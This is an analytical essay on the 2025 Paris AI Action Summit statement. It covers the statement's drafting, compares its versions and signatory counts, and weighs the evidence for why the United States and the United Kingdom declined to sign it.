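# The wording of the 2025 Paris AI statement that the United States and the United Kingdom objected to

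## The Paris Statement and how its text was settled

The Paris Statement, whose full title is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, is the closing text of the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission backed it. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, although both had backed the closing texts of the two earlier summits in the series.

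The British government began that series in November 2023 with a meeting at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The 28 countries and the EU that took part agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Britain and the United States led the way in creating AI safety institutes, state bodies that test models and do research but, as Torchio (2025) notes in *The Paris Summit*, have no real power to regulate. A smaller summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. France then changed both the scale and the subject. Attendance rose from a cap of 100 people at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris, from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley, but it had no theme of its own among the five on the Paris agenda, which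 were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

A summit statement of this kind creates no legal duties, and no court or agency enforces it. It records which goals the governments backing it share, which existing agreements they recognise and what they intend to do next. Its force is political, because officials can quote it in later negotiations, and a government that has accepted a phrase once will find it awkward to reject it a year later. Diplomats therefore bargain over single verbs. For instance, a commentary by eTrade for all, a development initiative on digital trade, explains that to "note" a commitment is far weaker than to endorse or support it.

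There is little support for the same commentary's view that calling the Paris text a "statement", where Bletchley had a "declaration", was a deliberate lowering of ambition. The European Commission was already preparing to endorse "summit statements" in November 2024, and the French presidency's own translation is titled *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025).

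### The six paragraphs and three footnotes

The French presidency (the Élysée) released the English text of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on the summit's second day. It has six numbered paragraphs, three footnotes and a list of signatories.

Paragraph 1 places the summit within development policy. The signatories speak of "accelerating progress towards the SDGs", the Sustainable Development Goals, seventeen goals on poverty, health, equality and the environment that UN members adopted in 2015. They also invoke the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a French-led development finance initiative from 2023. In a sentence about the summit's principles, they express a preference for open AI models, set between dashes and qualified by the words "in compliance with countries frameworks".

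Paragraph 2 has two sentences. The first is about "reinforcing the diversity of the AI ecosystem". The second describes an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" and an urgent need to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build AI capacity. "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments.

Paragraph 3 is the longest. It opens with a roll-call of existing work on AI by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20, and then sets out six priorities:

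- widening access to AI, so that digital divides shrink;
- "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", with an eye to international frameworks;
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- encouraging uses of AI that benefit work, labour markets and sustainable growth;
- "making AI sustainable for people and the planet";
- reinforcing international cooperation, so as to coordinate governance.

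The third priority is badly drafted in English. It ends with "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development", which reads as if market concentration drives recovery. The French translation gives the intended meaning, that avoiding concentration supports recovery. *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a transcription by the digital-policy observatory Digital Watch, corrects the English by adding a comma.

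Three actions follow the priorities. The first is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared public resources such as data, computing power and training. The second concerns energy, where the signatories mostly report that they have discussed the matter and welcome an observatory with the International Energy Agency. The third is a network of observatories on AI and jobs, for which the signatories "recognize the need".

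Paragraph 4 deals with governance. The signatories want a "global reflection" covering safety, sustainable development, innovation, international law, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also reaffirm their commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. Both come from the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The text commits participants to few other specific steps.

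Paragraph 5, on trust and safety, has three sentences. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity, the UN's term for the accuracy and reliability of public information. Paragraph 6 lists coming events, including a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand and the 2025 World AI Conference. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that the Élysée announced India as the next host of the series as the summit closed, which paragraph 6 does not mention.

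One of the three footnotes names the founding members of the Public Interest AI platform (Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India). Another links the phrase "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN process on internet policy that began in the early 2000s.

The remaining footnote, attached to the title, limits the whole Statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with "the approach of previous Summits". The Bletchley Declaration has no such sentence, so for that summit at least, "approach" must refer to practice rather than wording. The limit bears on the British position because a spokesman for the prime minister complained that the text did not address harder questions on national security. Military uses were deliberately excluded, but national security also covers things like cyberattacks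 by criminals or help with making weapons, which a civil-use text could have addressed. Nor is the Statement entirely confined to civil matters, since paragraph 4 mentions respect for humanitarian law, which is the law of armed conflict.

### The drafting, November 2024 to February 2025

The EU's part in the drafting is the best documented, because the European Commission needed the member states' permission to endorse even a non-binding text. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note dated 4 February, records that the Commission told the Council on 19 November 2024 that it meant to take part in the summit and endorse the resulting statements. On 2 December the Council, where the member states' governments sit, authorised it to negotiate. The Commission then took drafts to the Council's working party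 on telecommunications on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and delegations discussed them and sent written comments. The first of those drafts was presented in the last week of the Biden administration, before Donald Trump took office as US president on 20 January.

Outside the EU's files, the earliest trace of the statement is a report of 13 December 2024 by Frank Hersey, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, who had seen a draft closing statement. In *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*, Hersey (2024) wrote that the organisers hoped for international consensus on a system of AI governance. He also expected a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the network of AI safety institutes. These plans were much larger than the text released in February, which contains no such forum and does not mention the institutes.

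The hosts' draft circulated on 30 January. Reuters saw a copy, according to a report in Business Recorder (2025), and several people gave one to Transformer, an AI policy publication, which printed it in full in *Leaked* a few days before the summit. Experts Transformer consulted were scathing about the draft, and one already doubted that signing it would be in the Trump administration's interest. Few people expected substantial revisions.

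On 4 February the Commission sent the Council what it called the final version, revised to reflect the delegations' comments. The next day the member states' ambassadors agreed to a written vote. The Council of the European Union's *WRITTEN PROCEDURE to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave governments until noon on 6 February to answer yes or no, and the Council extended the deadline twice. The Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025) records that all delegations had voted in favour by 19:09 that evening. Italy attached a reservation saying it had too little detail about the Public Interest AI platform to decide whether to join. Italy is not among the nine founding members listed in the released footnote.

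So the EU had settled its position five days before the release, on a text it understood to be final. Washington had not publicly settled its own, and on the morning of 11 February Reuters still described it as an open question whether the United States would sign.

### Three versions compared

Three versions are public in full: the draft of 30 January, the version the Council circulated on 7 February, and the one the Élysée released on 11 February. The second is the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its cover note lists only "a minor update in the title" since the previous issue, so the body is presumably what the member states had approved the evening before.

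Line by line, the differences come to this:

| Passage | Draft of 30 January | Council version, 7 February | Released text, 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance (paragraph 1) | "XX countries" | "XX countries" | "over 100 countries" |
| Footnote on civil uses | None | Present | Present |
| Footnote naming the platform's founding members | None | None | Present |
| Footnote on the World Summit on the Information Society | None | None | Present |
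| Third sentence of paragraph 4 | Takes note of discussions in international fora | Reports work towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | Same as 30 January |
| Signatories | None | None | 73 entries |

Everything else is the same, including the mistakes. All three versions have "though the creation of network of Observatories" instead of "through the creation of a network", and all three spell the Council of Europe with a small c. Nobody seems to have proofread the text again after 30 January. The leaked draft has no footnotes, but they may have been lost when Transformer reproduced it as a web page. The copy of the final text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published has none either.

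The Paris Statement's sentence about mapping refers to the work of a group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group had met for seven months to chart which areas of AI governance already had rules or institutions and which had gaps. Its co-chairs, Abhishek Singh of India's electronics and IT ministry and Henri Verdier, France's digital ambassador, describe the exercise in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives, based on reports from the organisations running them. The rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those reports.

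The draft of 30 January already contained the wording about international fora. The mapping sentence then appeared in its place in the Council's version, and the earlier wording was back on 11 February. The mapping sentence may have been cut to avoid drawing attention to an unpublished document, but this sequence complicates that explanation. EU delegations may have obtained the sentence at their meeting on 31 January, with the hosts later reversing the change, or the Commission may have been working from a parallel draft that never matched the hosts' own. It is unclear from the documents which happened. Either way, the EU's governments seem to have approved one sentence that the summit did not issue. The next sentence, which contains the commitment to the two UN bodies, is identical in every version.

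The passages that stayed the same are more relevant to the dispute with Washington and London than those that changed. All three versions have the same wording on the diversity of the AI ecosystem, the inclusive approach, gender equality, the SDGs, sustainability "for people and the planet" and the UN's Global Dialogue. The texts don't show whether either government asked for changes to these passages after 30 January, but if either did, the hosts made no visible changes.

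Neither France nor the Council has published the drafts of 14 and 21 January, but reports about earlier versions show that negotiators made cuts. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, recounts that an early draft obtained by MLex committed signatories to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. In the final text, signatories only "note" those commitments. The later leaked draft already has "note", so that change happened before 30 January. The mention of the safety institutes' network, which Hersey also lists as cut, had been removed by then too.

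On 4 February, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the draft had been weakened further on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance, and that it gave more prominence to the UN and less to the OECD. The cuts may have been an early concession to Washington, since the Trump administration could be expected to object to some of those subjects, but the larger role for the UN does not fit that explanation well. EU delegations were also sending in comments throughout January, and a register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a set from Austria dated 31 January. Several parties could have been responsible for the cuts, and the public documents do not identify which.

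### Fifty-eight, 60 or 61 signatories

Reports of the summit disagree on how many signed, largely because of the list that the Élysée first released. It has 73 numbered entries under the heading "Signatories". The first 58 are states, but Estonia is listed twice, as numbers 15 and 16, so the list names only 57 states. International bodies such as UNESCO, the UN and the OECD follow, then research institutes, campaign groups and a company, Hugging Face. Entry 61 is "European Commission (and the 27 member states)", although each of the 27 already has its own entry.

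The Élysée then corrected the list by removing a duplicate entry for Estonia and adding Cambodia at number 7, which raised the actual number of countries from 57 to 58. The corrected version, attached to the Élysée's French translation, has 60 entries: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It matches the Canadian copy.

Most of the published figures fit the corrected list. MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025) gives 58 countries plus the two unions, and The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gives 58 countries. Torchio's "60 actors" are the same 58 plus the unions. The figure of 61 is harder to explain. CSIS applies it to "countries and regional blocs" together, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries plus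 the two unions. Late signatures may account for some of this. The Élysée said on the day that more countries could join in the hours after the event, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The figure may also be a miscount from the first list, where the European Commission is number 61.

On any of these counts, many of the roughly 100 countries at the summit did not sign. Of the 28 countries listed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 22, including China, are on the corrected list of those that backed the Paris Statement. The other six are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, also backed the Paris Statement. A country missing from the list did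 not necessarily refuse to sign, and reporting on the summit concentrated on the United States and the United Kingdom.

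## What is known about the American and British objections

Neither government appears to have published a list of the phrases in the Paris statement that it objected to. On the day of the release, the Deccan Herald reported that the United States and Britain "did not immediately explain their reasons" for not signing. Britain gave some reasons that afternoon, and its ministers repeated them for months. The United States seems never to have given a reason that refers to the text.

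The strongest evidence about the American and British objections is what ministers, officials or government spokespeople said for quotation. A spokesperson's statement counts even when the newspaper prints no name, because the spokesperson is speaking for the government. Other unnamed sources are weaker evidence. Some of them sat in on the talks, but readers cannot judge who they were or what they hoped to achieve by speaking. Commentators' inferences from a government's general policy to its likely motives are weaker still, although they may well be right.

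### American statements on the record

JD Vance, the US vice president, addressed the summit on 11 February, and commentators have relied heavily on his speech to explain the American refusal. The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) runs to 2,364 words, and none of them concern the Statement. Vance did not say whether the United States would sign. He never used the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", and he did not mention climate change or the UN. He built the speech around four principles:

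- American AI will remain the "gold standard", and the United States will be the partner of choice for countries and businesses that adopt AI.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", so the administration will encourage growth.
- AI must stay free from ideological bias, and American AI will not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
- The administration will keep to a "pro-worker growth path", so that AI creates jobs in the United States.

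The fourth principle is consistent with the Statement, which also makes AI that benefits work and labour markets a priority. Vance also promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech" and warned against an industry dominated by "massive players", which is close to the Statement's line on avoiding market concentration. The second principle is harder to compare with the text because his examples of bad regulation were two binding EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data, whereas the Statement regulates nothing.

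Vance's third principle comes closest to the disputed wording. He complained that governments, businesses and nonprofits had used AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas", and gave the example of image generators that depicted George Washington as black. He also objected to rules against "so-called misinformation". A government with these views could easily object to a text that calls for inclusive AI and promises to address risks to information integrity. But Vance did not make that connection himself. He was speaking about American AI policy in general, and he directed much of his criticism at European regulators.

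Some commentators linked the American refusal to sign to Vance's speech, though he had not done so himself. The German broadcaster DW explained the refusal by citing the reservations in the speech. The philosopher John Tasioulas also looked to the speech for insight into the refusal, in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*. This is a sensible approach when there is no official explanation, but the speech shows only which objections would have been plausible.

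Vance's remarks about safety are weak evidence that the United States refused to sign because of the Statement's safety content. He opened by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and later said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but near the end he said that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window". Safety also takes up very little of the Statement, so a government that wanted less talk of it had already got most of what it wanted. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh complains that the organisers' leaked draft made "only the most cursory allusion to the Bletchley aims".

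A clearer official statement came a year later, at the next summit in the series. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarises a speech there by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Kratsios called for a firm rejection of "attempts at global governance of AI", arguing that AI adoption cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". In Paris, one unnamed official had attributed this sort of objection to Washington. However, the White House summary does not mention the Paris Statement, and the American position may have hardened after the Paris summit. Vance had asked there for international regulatory regimes that foster AI "rather than strangles it", which criticises the content of international rules without ruling them out.

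### What unnamed sources said about Washington

The press reported American objections before the hosts released the text. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, The Times reported on 10 February, the first day of the summit, that the United States had set conditions that the statement not mention existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future), the environmental impacts of AI, or the United Nations.

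If that report was right, the hosts refused Washington on two of the three points. The draft of 30 January and the released text both mention the environment and the UN, in the same words. If the United States had made removing them a condition of signing, it would have had a simple reason not to sign. Neither text mentions existential risk. American pressure may have removed it before the January draft, but the French hosts had little wish to include it anyway. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

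By the next day, the reported objection was to different words. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions reports of American unease about a text that "is said to include" the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* refers to reports of disquiet among US officials and quotes the same phrase. Neither outlet says who the officials were or whether they objected to that phrase specifically. Both may depend on the same earlier reporting, so they should not count as two separate confirmations. LBC's "is said to include" suggests that its reporter did not have the text, and the quoted phrase puts "sustainable" first, which matches the French title but not the English one.

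The Financial Times's *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* gives the most specific account of the negotiations. An official from a signatory country who was present for talks on the text told the newspaper that language around multilateralism had put the United States off. Multilateralism means governments acting together, usually through international organisations. The article then quotes the Statement's priority on "reinforcing international co-operation to promote co-ordination in international governance". It is unclear whether the official pointed to that line or the reporters chose it as an illustration.

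Unlike most of the other sources, this official was in a position to know. But the official represented a government on the other side of the disagreement, and may have preferred to describe the Americans as hostile to cooperation in general. The explanation fits what the administration was doing elsewhere. An analysis in Worldcrunch placed the refusal alongside Donald Trump's withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, which he had ordered within weeks of taking office.

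PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025), which summarises a Reuters report, gives another explanation. It cites a source close to the organisers who suggested that the refusal was expected, given American resistance to stringent regulation. The summary needs some care because it wrongly describes Vance as representing the Biden administration. The explanation is also vague. Resistance to regulation would explain American dislike of the EU's laws better than a refusal to sign a text that creates no legal duties, unless Washington thought the Statement endorsed the European approach.

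These accounts partly overlap. The objections to the UN and to multilateralism may well be the same, and "sustainable" could refer to the environmental passages. But inclusion is not among the conditions that Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes to The Times, and the official who spoke to the Financial Times is not reported as mentioning it. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes separately that people "widely speculated" that language on diversity and inclusivity was part of the reason. CSIS combines the objections, writing that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the focus on multilateralism and at references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. This is a fair summary of the press coverage, but it gives no source of its own, so later writers who cite it are in effect citing the same few newspaper reports.

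China also backed the Statement, and Vance warned the summit against partnering with authoritarian regimes, but none of these reports gives China's support as a reason for the American refusal.

### The British government's reasons

Britain explained its position in stages on 11 February. When LBC published its report at 13:54, Downing Street would not comment on what it called "live" discussions. *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a brief from the news service OODA Loop, reports that Downing Street said Britain "hadn't been able to agree all parts of the leaders' declaration" and would only sign up to initiatives in the national interest. Downing Street did not say which parts were the problem. By 16:47, Lloyd, Hughes and Landi (2025) had reported an explanation from No 10 in *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*.

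The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that Britain "agreed with much of the leader's declaration". The spokesperson objected that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security" or the difficulties that AI creates for it. A Downing Street spokesperson added that the decision not to sign was about the national interest and "ensuring the balance between opportunity and security".

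Both British complaints are about things the text lacks. Neither identifies a phrase that Britain wanted to remove, so the British position is quite unlike the one that the press attributed to Washington. Summaries can hide this difference. The BBC's article begins by saying that Britain had concerns about national security and "global governance", which a reader could take to mean that Britain disliked global governance itself. In the full quotation, the spokesperson complains about a lack of clarity. This may mean that Britain wanted more detail on how governance would work, or that it did not want to endorse new arrangements before it knew what they involved. The spokesperson did not say which.

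Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". Members of Parliament and peers tried to find out. On 12 February, a peer asked what the government thought of the declaration and whether it planned to propose amendments. Lord Vallance's written answer of 26 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeated the two complaints almost word for word and did not mention amendments.

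Feryal Clark, a minister in the technology department, gave more detail about the negotiations in an answer on 7 March (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She wrote that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" reflecting its commitment to balance opportunity with security, but that the parties could not agree on all parts of the declaration. So Britain had sought changes and failed to get at least some of them. Clark did not repeat the complaint about global governance, but she noted that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on the workforce. That makes it less likely that Britain objected to the subject of sustainability itself.

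Baroness Twycross (2025) returned to the original wording in a letter of 24 July to Lord Effingham, who had raised the matter in the House of Lords earlier that month. Her letter makes the same two complaints as the spokesperson's February statement. This shows that the government kept to its position, but it adds little to the evidence, since Vallance and Twycross were plainly using the same prepared text. In more than five months, none of these ministers quoted a phrase from the Statement that Britain could not accept.

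Britain's concern about security matches what its government was saying and doing at the time. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, according to CSIS. The complaint about governance is harder to check against British policy because it is so general.

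### What unnamed British sources said

Two unnamed sources described the British objections differently from the spokesperson. A person "close to the British government" suggested to the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". According to PYMNTS's summary of a Reuters report, a British government source cited concerns over specific language that Britain had been unable to amend, and said the approach in Paris differed from that of Britain's own 2023 summit.

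The source's claim that Britain found the statement "too restrictive" is difficult to reconcile with the official complaint that it lacked practical clarity. Both could be true of different passages, for instance if Britain found the governance paragraph vague and some of the stated priorities too close to a commitment to regulate. But the source gave no example, and a person close to a government may know less about a negotiation than the officials who conducted it. In the University of Oxford's commentary, Tasioulas supports the general idea by pointing to Britain's existing preference for a less precautionary approach to regulation than the EU's, but he was reasoning from policy and had no inside account of the talks.

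The Reuters source is easier to believe because Clark said much the same on the record a month later. The timing also fits. City AM reports that Kyle told Politico on Monday 10 February that Britain "was in negotiations" and "engaging fully with the French". By then the EU's member states had approved a text that the European Commission had described to them as final. The hosts could still have reopened it, but a substantive change would have meant going back to 27 governments with a day left. Britain may have asked too late, though it might have received the same answer in January. Reuters did not report which language was at issue, perhaps because the source did not say.

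### The claim that London followed Washington

Many people assumed that Britain refused because the United States did. LBC reported on the day that Britain "is said to have followed the US". The American objections became public first, which fits this reading. Britain also had a possible motive. Trump had just decided to impose steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect Britain, and the BBC described a government trying to keep good relations with his administration while building closer ties with the EU. Kyle called the United States an "unignorable force" when Politico asked him about the summit. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners.

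A Downing Street spokesperson denied that the decision was about the US, saying "this is about our own national interest". The prime minister's official spokesperson went further at a briefing, saying that they "were not aware of the US reasons or position", according to City AM. This is hard to take at face value, because the American objections had been in the newspapers since the day before and Kyle had been answering questions after they became public. Perhaps the spokesperson meant only that the US had not formally told Britain why it would refuse.

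Outside observers disagree about why Britain declined to sign. Tasioulas thought the refusal appeared to reflect both strategic alignment with the United States and Britain's own regulatory preferences. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls the alignment explanation an "undeniably convenient narrative" and looks instead for causes in domestic policy, including the Starmer government's programme for AI. CSIS says that the two countries declined "for very different reasons", but its account of Britain's reasons relies on the spokesperson's statement, which sceptics doubt.

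None of these accounts includes a source who describes the two governments discussing whether to sign. The sequence of events would look much the same whether Britain copied the American decision or reached its own a little later. Even so, if the United States had signed, it is hard to imagine Britain refusing on its own to sign a non-binding text that it mostly agreed with. The American refusal probably made the British one easier, though Britain's official complaints could still be sincere. If so, those complaints are a poor guide to what the United States objected to, and American dislike of a phrase is no evidence that Britain disliked it.

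### Three questions to ask of each phrase

With accounts this uneven, it is easy to pick out a phrase that the Trump administration would obviously dislike and call it the reason for the refusal. Three questions make the exercise more disciplined:

1. Is the phrase in the text that the Élysée released?
2. Does it conflict with a policy that the government in question had stated?
3. Did anyone report that this government objected to it, and was the report on the record, from an unnamed source or an inference?

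The reported objections need to be checked against the text because some concern things it does not contain, such as existential risk. Washington may well have wanted existential risk kept out, but it cannot have refused to sign because of a passage that was not there. Britain objected to omissions, so its complaints need to be checked by seeing whether the text really lacks practical detail on governance and discussion of national security.

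Vance told the summit that the Trump administration, then about three weeks old, was still developing its AI action plan. An order or speech from before 11 February 2025 is therefore better evidence of a motive for not signing than one from later that year, or than Kratsios's remarks in 2026. Later statements can show that an objection lasted, but they could not have influenced the decision not to sign.

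The third question is meant to exclude objections that exist only in commentary. For example, paragraph 2 of the official English text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, says that the summit's approach will enable AI to be "human rights based" and "human-centric". None of the press reports described here mentions an American objection to either term, though someone could construct one. Each phrase also needs separate answers for Washington and London, because the answers can differ.

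A phrase that meets all three conditions is a plausible reason for refusing to sign, but it may not have been the decisive one. Governments weigh a text as a whole, and officials who dislike its general direction may never single out a particular sentence. The Reuters source on the British side mentioned specific language, so Britain probably did object to a particular passage. The United States may not have accepted any rewording at the summit.

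## Inclusion, diversity and gender equality

Donald Trump began closing the federal government's diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes on his first day in office, three weeks before the Paris summit ended. DEI is the American term for programmes that promote the representation and fair treatment of different groups. The Paris Statement has "inclusive" in its title, so the word was a plausible reason for the American objection. Whether it was a reason depends partly on what "inclusive" means in the Statement and partly on whether that meaning mattered to American officials.

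### What the words mean in the Statement

Counting the title, "inclusive" occurs five times in the Statement, "diversity" twice, and "inequalities" and "gender equality" once each. In a text on international AI policy, such words can refer to:

- access to AI for poorer countries, which diplomats discuss in terms of "digital divides" and "capacity-building" (helping a country acquire the skills, computers and data it lacks);
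- participation, meaning that smaller countries, companies, researchers and campaign groups have a say in how AI is governed;
- fair treatment of social groups, such as women or ethnic minorities, which is the usual meaning of "inclusion" in DEI.

The nine uses, in the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, are these:

| Place | Wording | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence" | Undefined, but probably access |
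| Paragraph 2 | "the diversity of the AI ecosystem" | Variety among the developers and suppliers of AI |
| Paragraph 2 | "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" | Participation |
| Paragraph 2 | "narrow the inequalities and assist developing countries" | Access |
| Paragraph 3 | "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical" | Undefined: access or fair treatment |
| Paragraph 4 | "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" | Participation |
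| Paragraph 4 | "gender equality" | Fair treatment |
| Paragraph 4 | "linguistic diversity" | Variety of languages, and access for their speakers |
| Paragraph 6 | "a sustainable and inclusive AI" | Same as the title |

Only "gender equality" is plainly about a social group. "Diversity" of the ecosystem most likely means that a few large firms should not supply everyone's AI, an aim that Vance shared in his summit speech. In technology policy, an "ecosystem" is all the companies, laboratories and suppliers in a field, and "ecosystem" appears elsewhere in the Statement only in the passage on the shared resources of the Public Interest AI platform. The signatories also want to avoid market concentration, and "diversity" never refers to the make-up of a workforce or a population.

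"Inequalities" is a little less clear because the signatories do not say who is unequal to whom. But the rest of the sentence is about helping developing countries build AI capacity, so they probably mean inequality between countries.

The title and paragraph 6 are vaguer. Paragraph 1 is the best clue to what they mean, since it describes the summit's aims as advancing the public interest and bridging digital divides. Paragraph 6 also contains the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI", which LBC and City AM linked to American unease. The phrase was already in the draft that Transformer leaked before the summit, so the reported objection may have been to actual wording in the text, even if the reporters had not seen it.

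"Inclusive" is hardest to interpret in paragraph 3, which lists "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent" as a priority. Here the word describes AI itself, which could mean that AI systems should treat social groups fairly or represent them in their output. The signatories give no sign that they meant this. They never mention race, ethnicity, disability, bias or discrimination, which is surprising in a text on inclusive AI, since algorithmic discrimination is one of the most familiar concerns about the technology. They do not use "equity" or "equitable" either. But they do not rule out this reading, which is the one most likely to trouble the Trump administration.

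### American policy on 11 February 2025

Three executive orders from January 2025 bear on this wording. An executive order directs the federal government's actions but cannot change existing law.

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing*, an order that called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes "illegal and immoral discrimination" and told officials to end them "under whatever name they appear". Agencies had sixty days to close their DEI offices, abolish the posts, and end "equity-related" grants and contracts. They also had to report whether anyone had "misleadingly relabeled" such work to keep it going. The order covers federal employment, contractors and grant recipients. It does not define inclusion or address international statements.

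On the same day Trump signed *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism* (published in the Federal Register on 30 January), an order that makes it federal policy to recognise two unchangeable sexes. Officials must use "sex" and not "gender" in applicable federal documents when they administer or enforce distinctions based on sex. They must also stop issuing messages that promote "gender ideology", which the order describes as replacing biological sex with self-assessed gender identity. The order does not mention gender equality, and Trump presented it as a defence of women's rights.

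The Trump administration's order on AI, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed on 23 January. Its opening section says that the United States must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but the order defines neither term. Its policy section is about American dominance in AI, for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Vance repeated the phrase "ideological bias" in Paris, and an official who had his example of the George Washington images in mind could read the priority in paragraph 3 as an instruction to make AI systems behave that way. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green suggest that some people may see the call for inclusive AI as a form of ideological bias, but they do not attribute this view to any official.

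In July 2025 Trump signed another order, against "woke AI" in federal procurement, which treated DEI as a source of ideological bias in AI models. This suggests that the January phrase referred partly to DEI, but the July order came five months after the decision in Paris and so could not have influenced it.

None of the January orders told diplomats which words to reject, but Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, extended the domestic policy to foreign policy. According to AFP's *Rubio to do away with climate, 'cultural' priorities at US State Dept* (2025), he announced on 22 January that American diplomacy would drop "political and cultural causes that are divisive at home and deeply unpopular abroad".

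The consequences were visible at the UN before the Paris summit opened. At a meeting of UNICEF's executive board in early February, the United States tried to amend routine plans for the agency's work in individual countries, including Ethiopia, Iraq and Paraguay, so that they called on UNICEF to drop DEI and "gender ideology". When this failed, it forced a vote, the first in the board's history according to the broadcaster DZRH. Jonathan Shrier, the American representative, explained the vote on 7 February, four days before the Paris Statement came out. He said in *Explanation of Vote on UNICEF agenda item 5(a)* (Shrier, 2025) that the United States could not accept documents whose "terms and concepts" clashed with Trump's new orders.

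This is the best available evidence of how American diplomats were applying the orders when governments were settling the Paris text. The speech comes from a blog for former UNICEF staff, but UNICEF's *First regular session 2025* (2025) lists the recorded vote and an American statement. Shrier complained about "terms" as well as "concepts", though he quoted no phrase from the plans. One reader of the blog, who had helped to write such plans, read the Iraqi one several times and found no "DEI propaganda" in it, but guessed that a phrase like "gender-transformative" services might have attracted attention. That is only one person's opinion, but it raises the possibility that the United States was objecting to certain words wherever they appeared.

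### The argument that "inclusive" caused the refusal

Commentators usually state this argument in a sentence, but it has four premises:

1. The Paris Statement calls for inclusive AI.
2. By 11 February 2025, the Trump administration opposed such wording in international texts.
3. American negotiators objected to it in this text.
4. The objection was serious enough to decide whether the United States signed.

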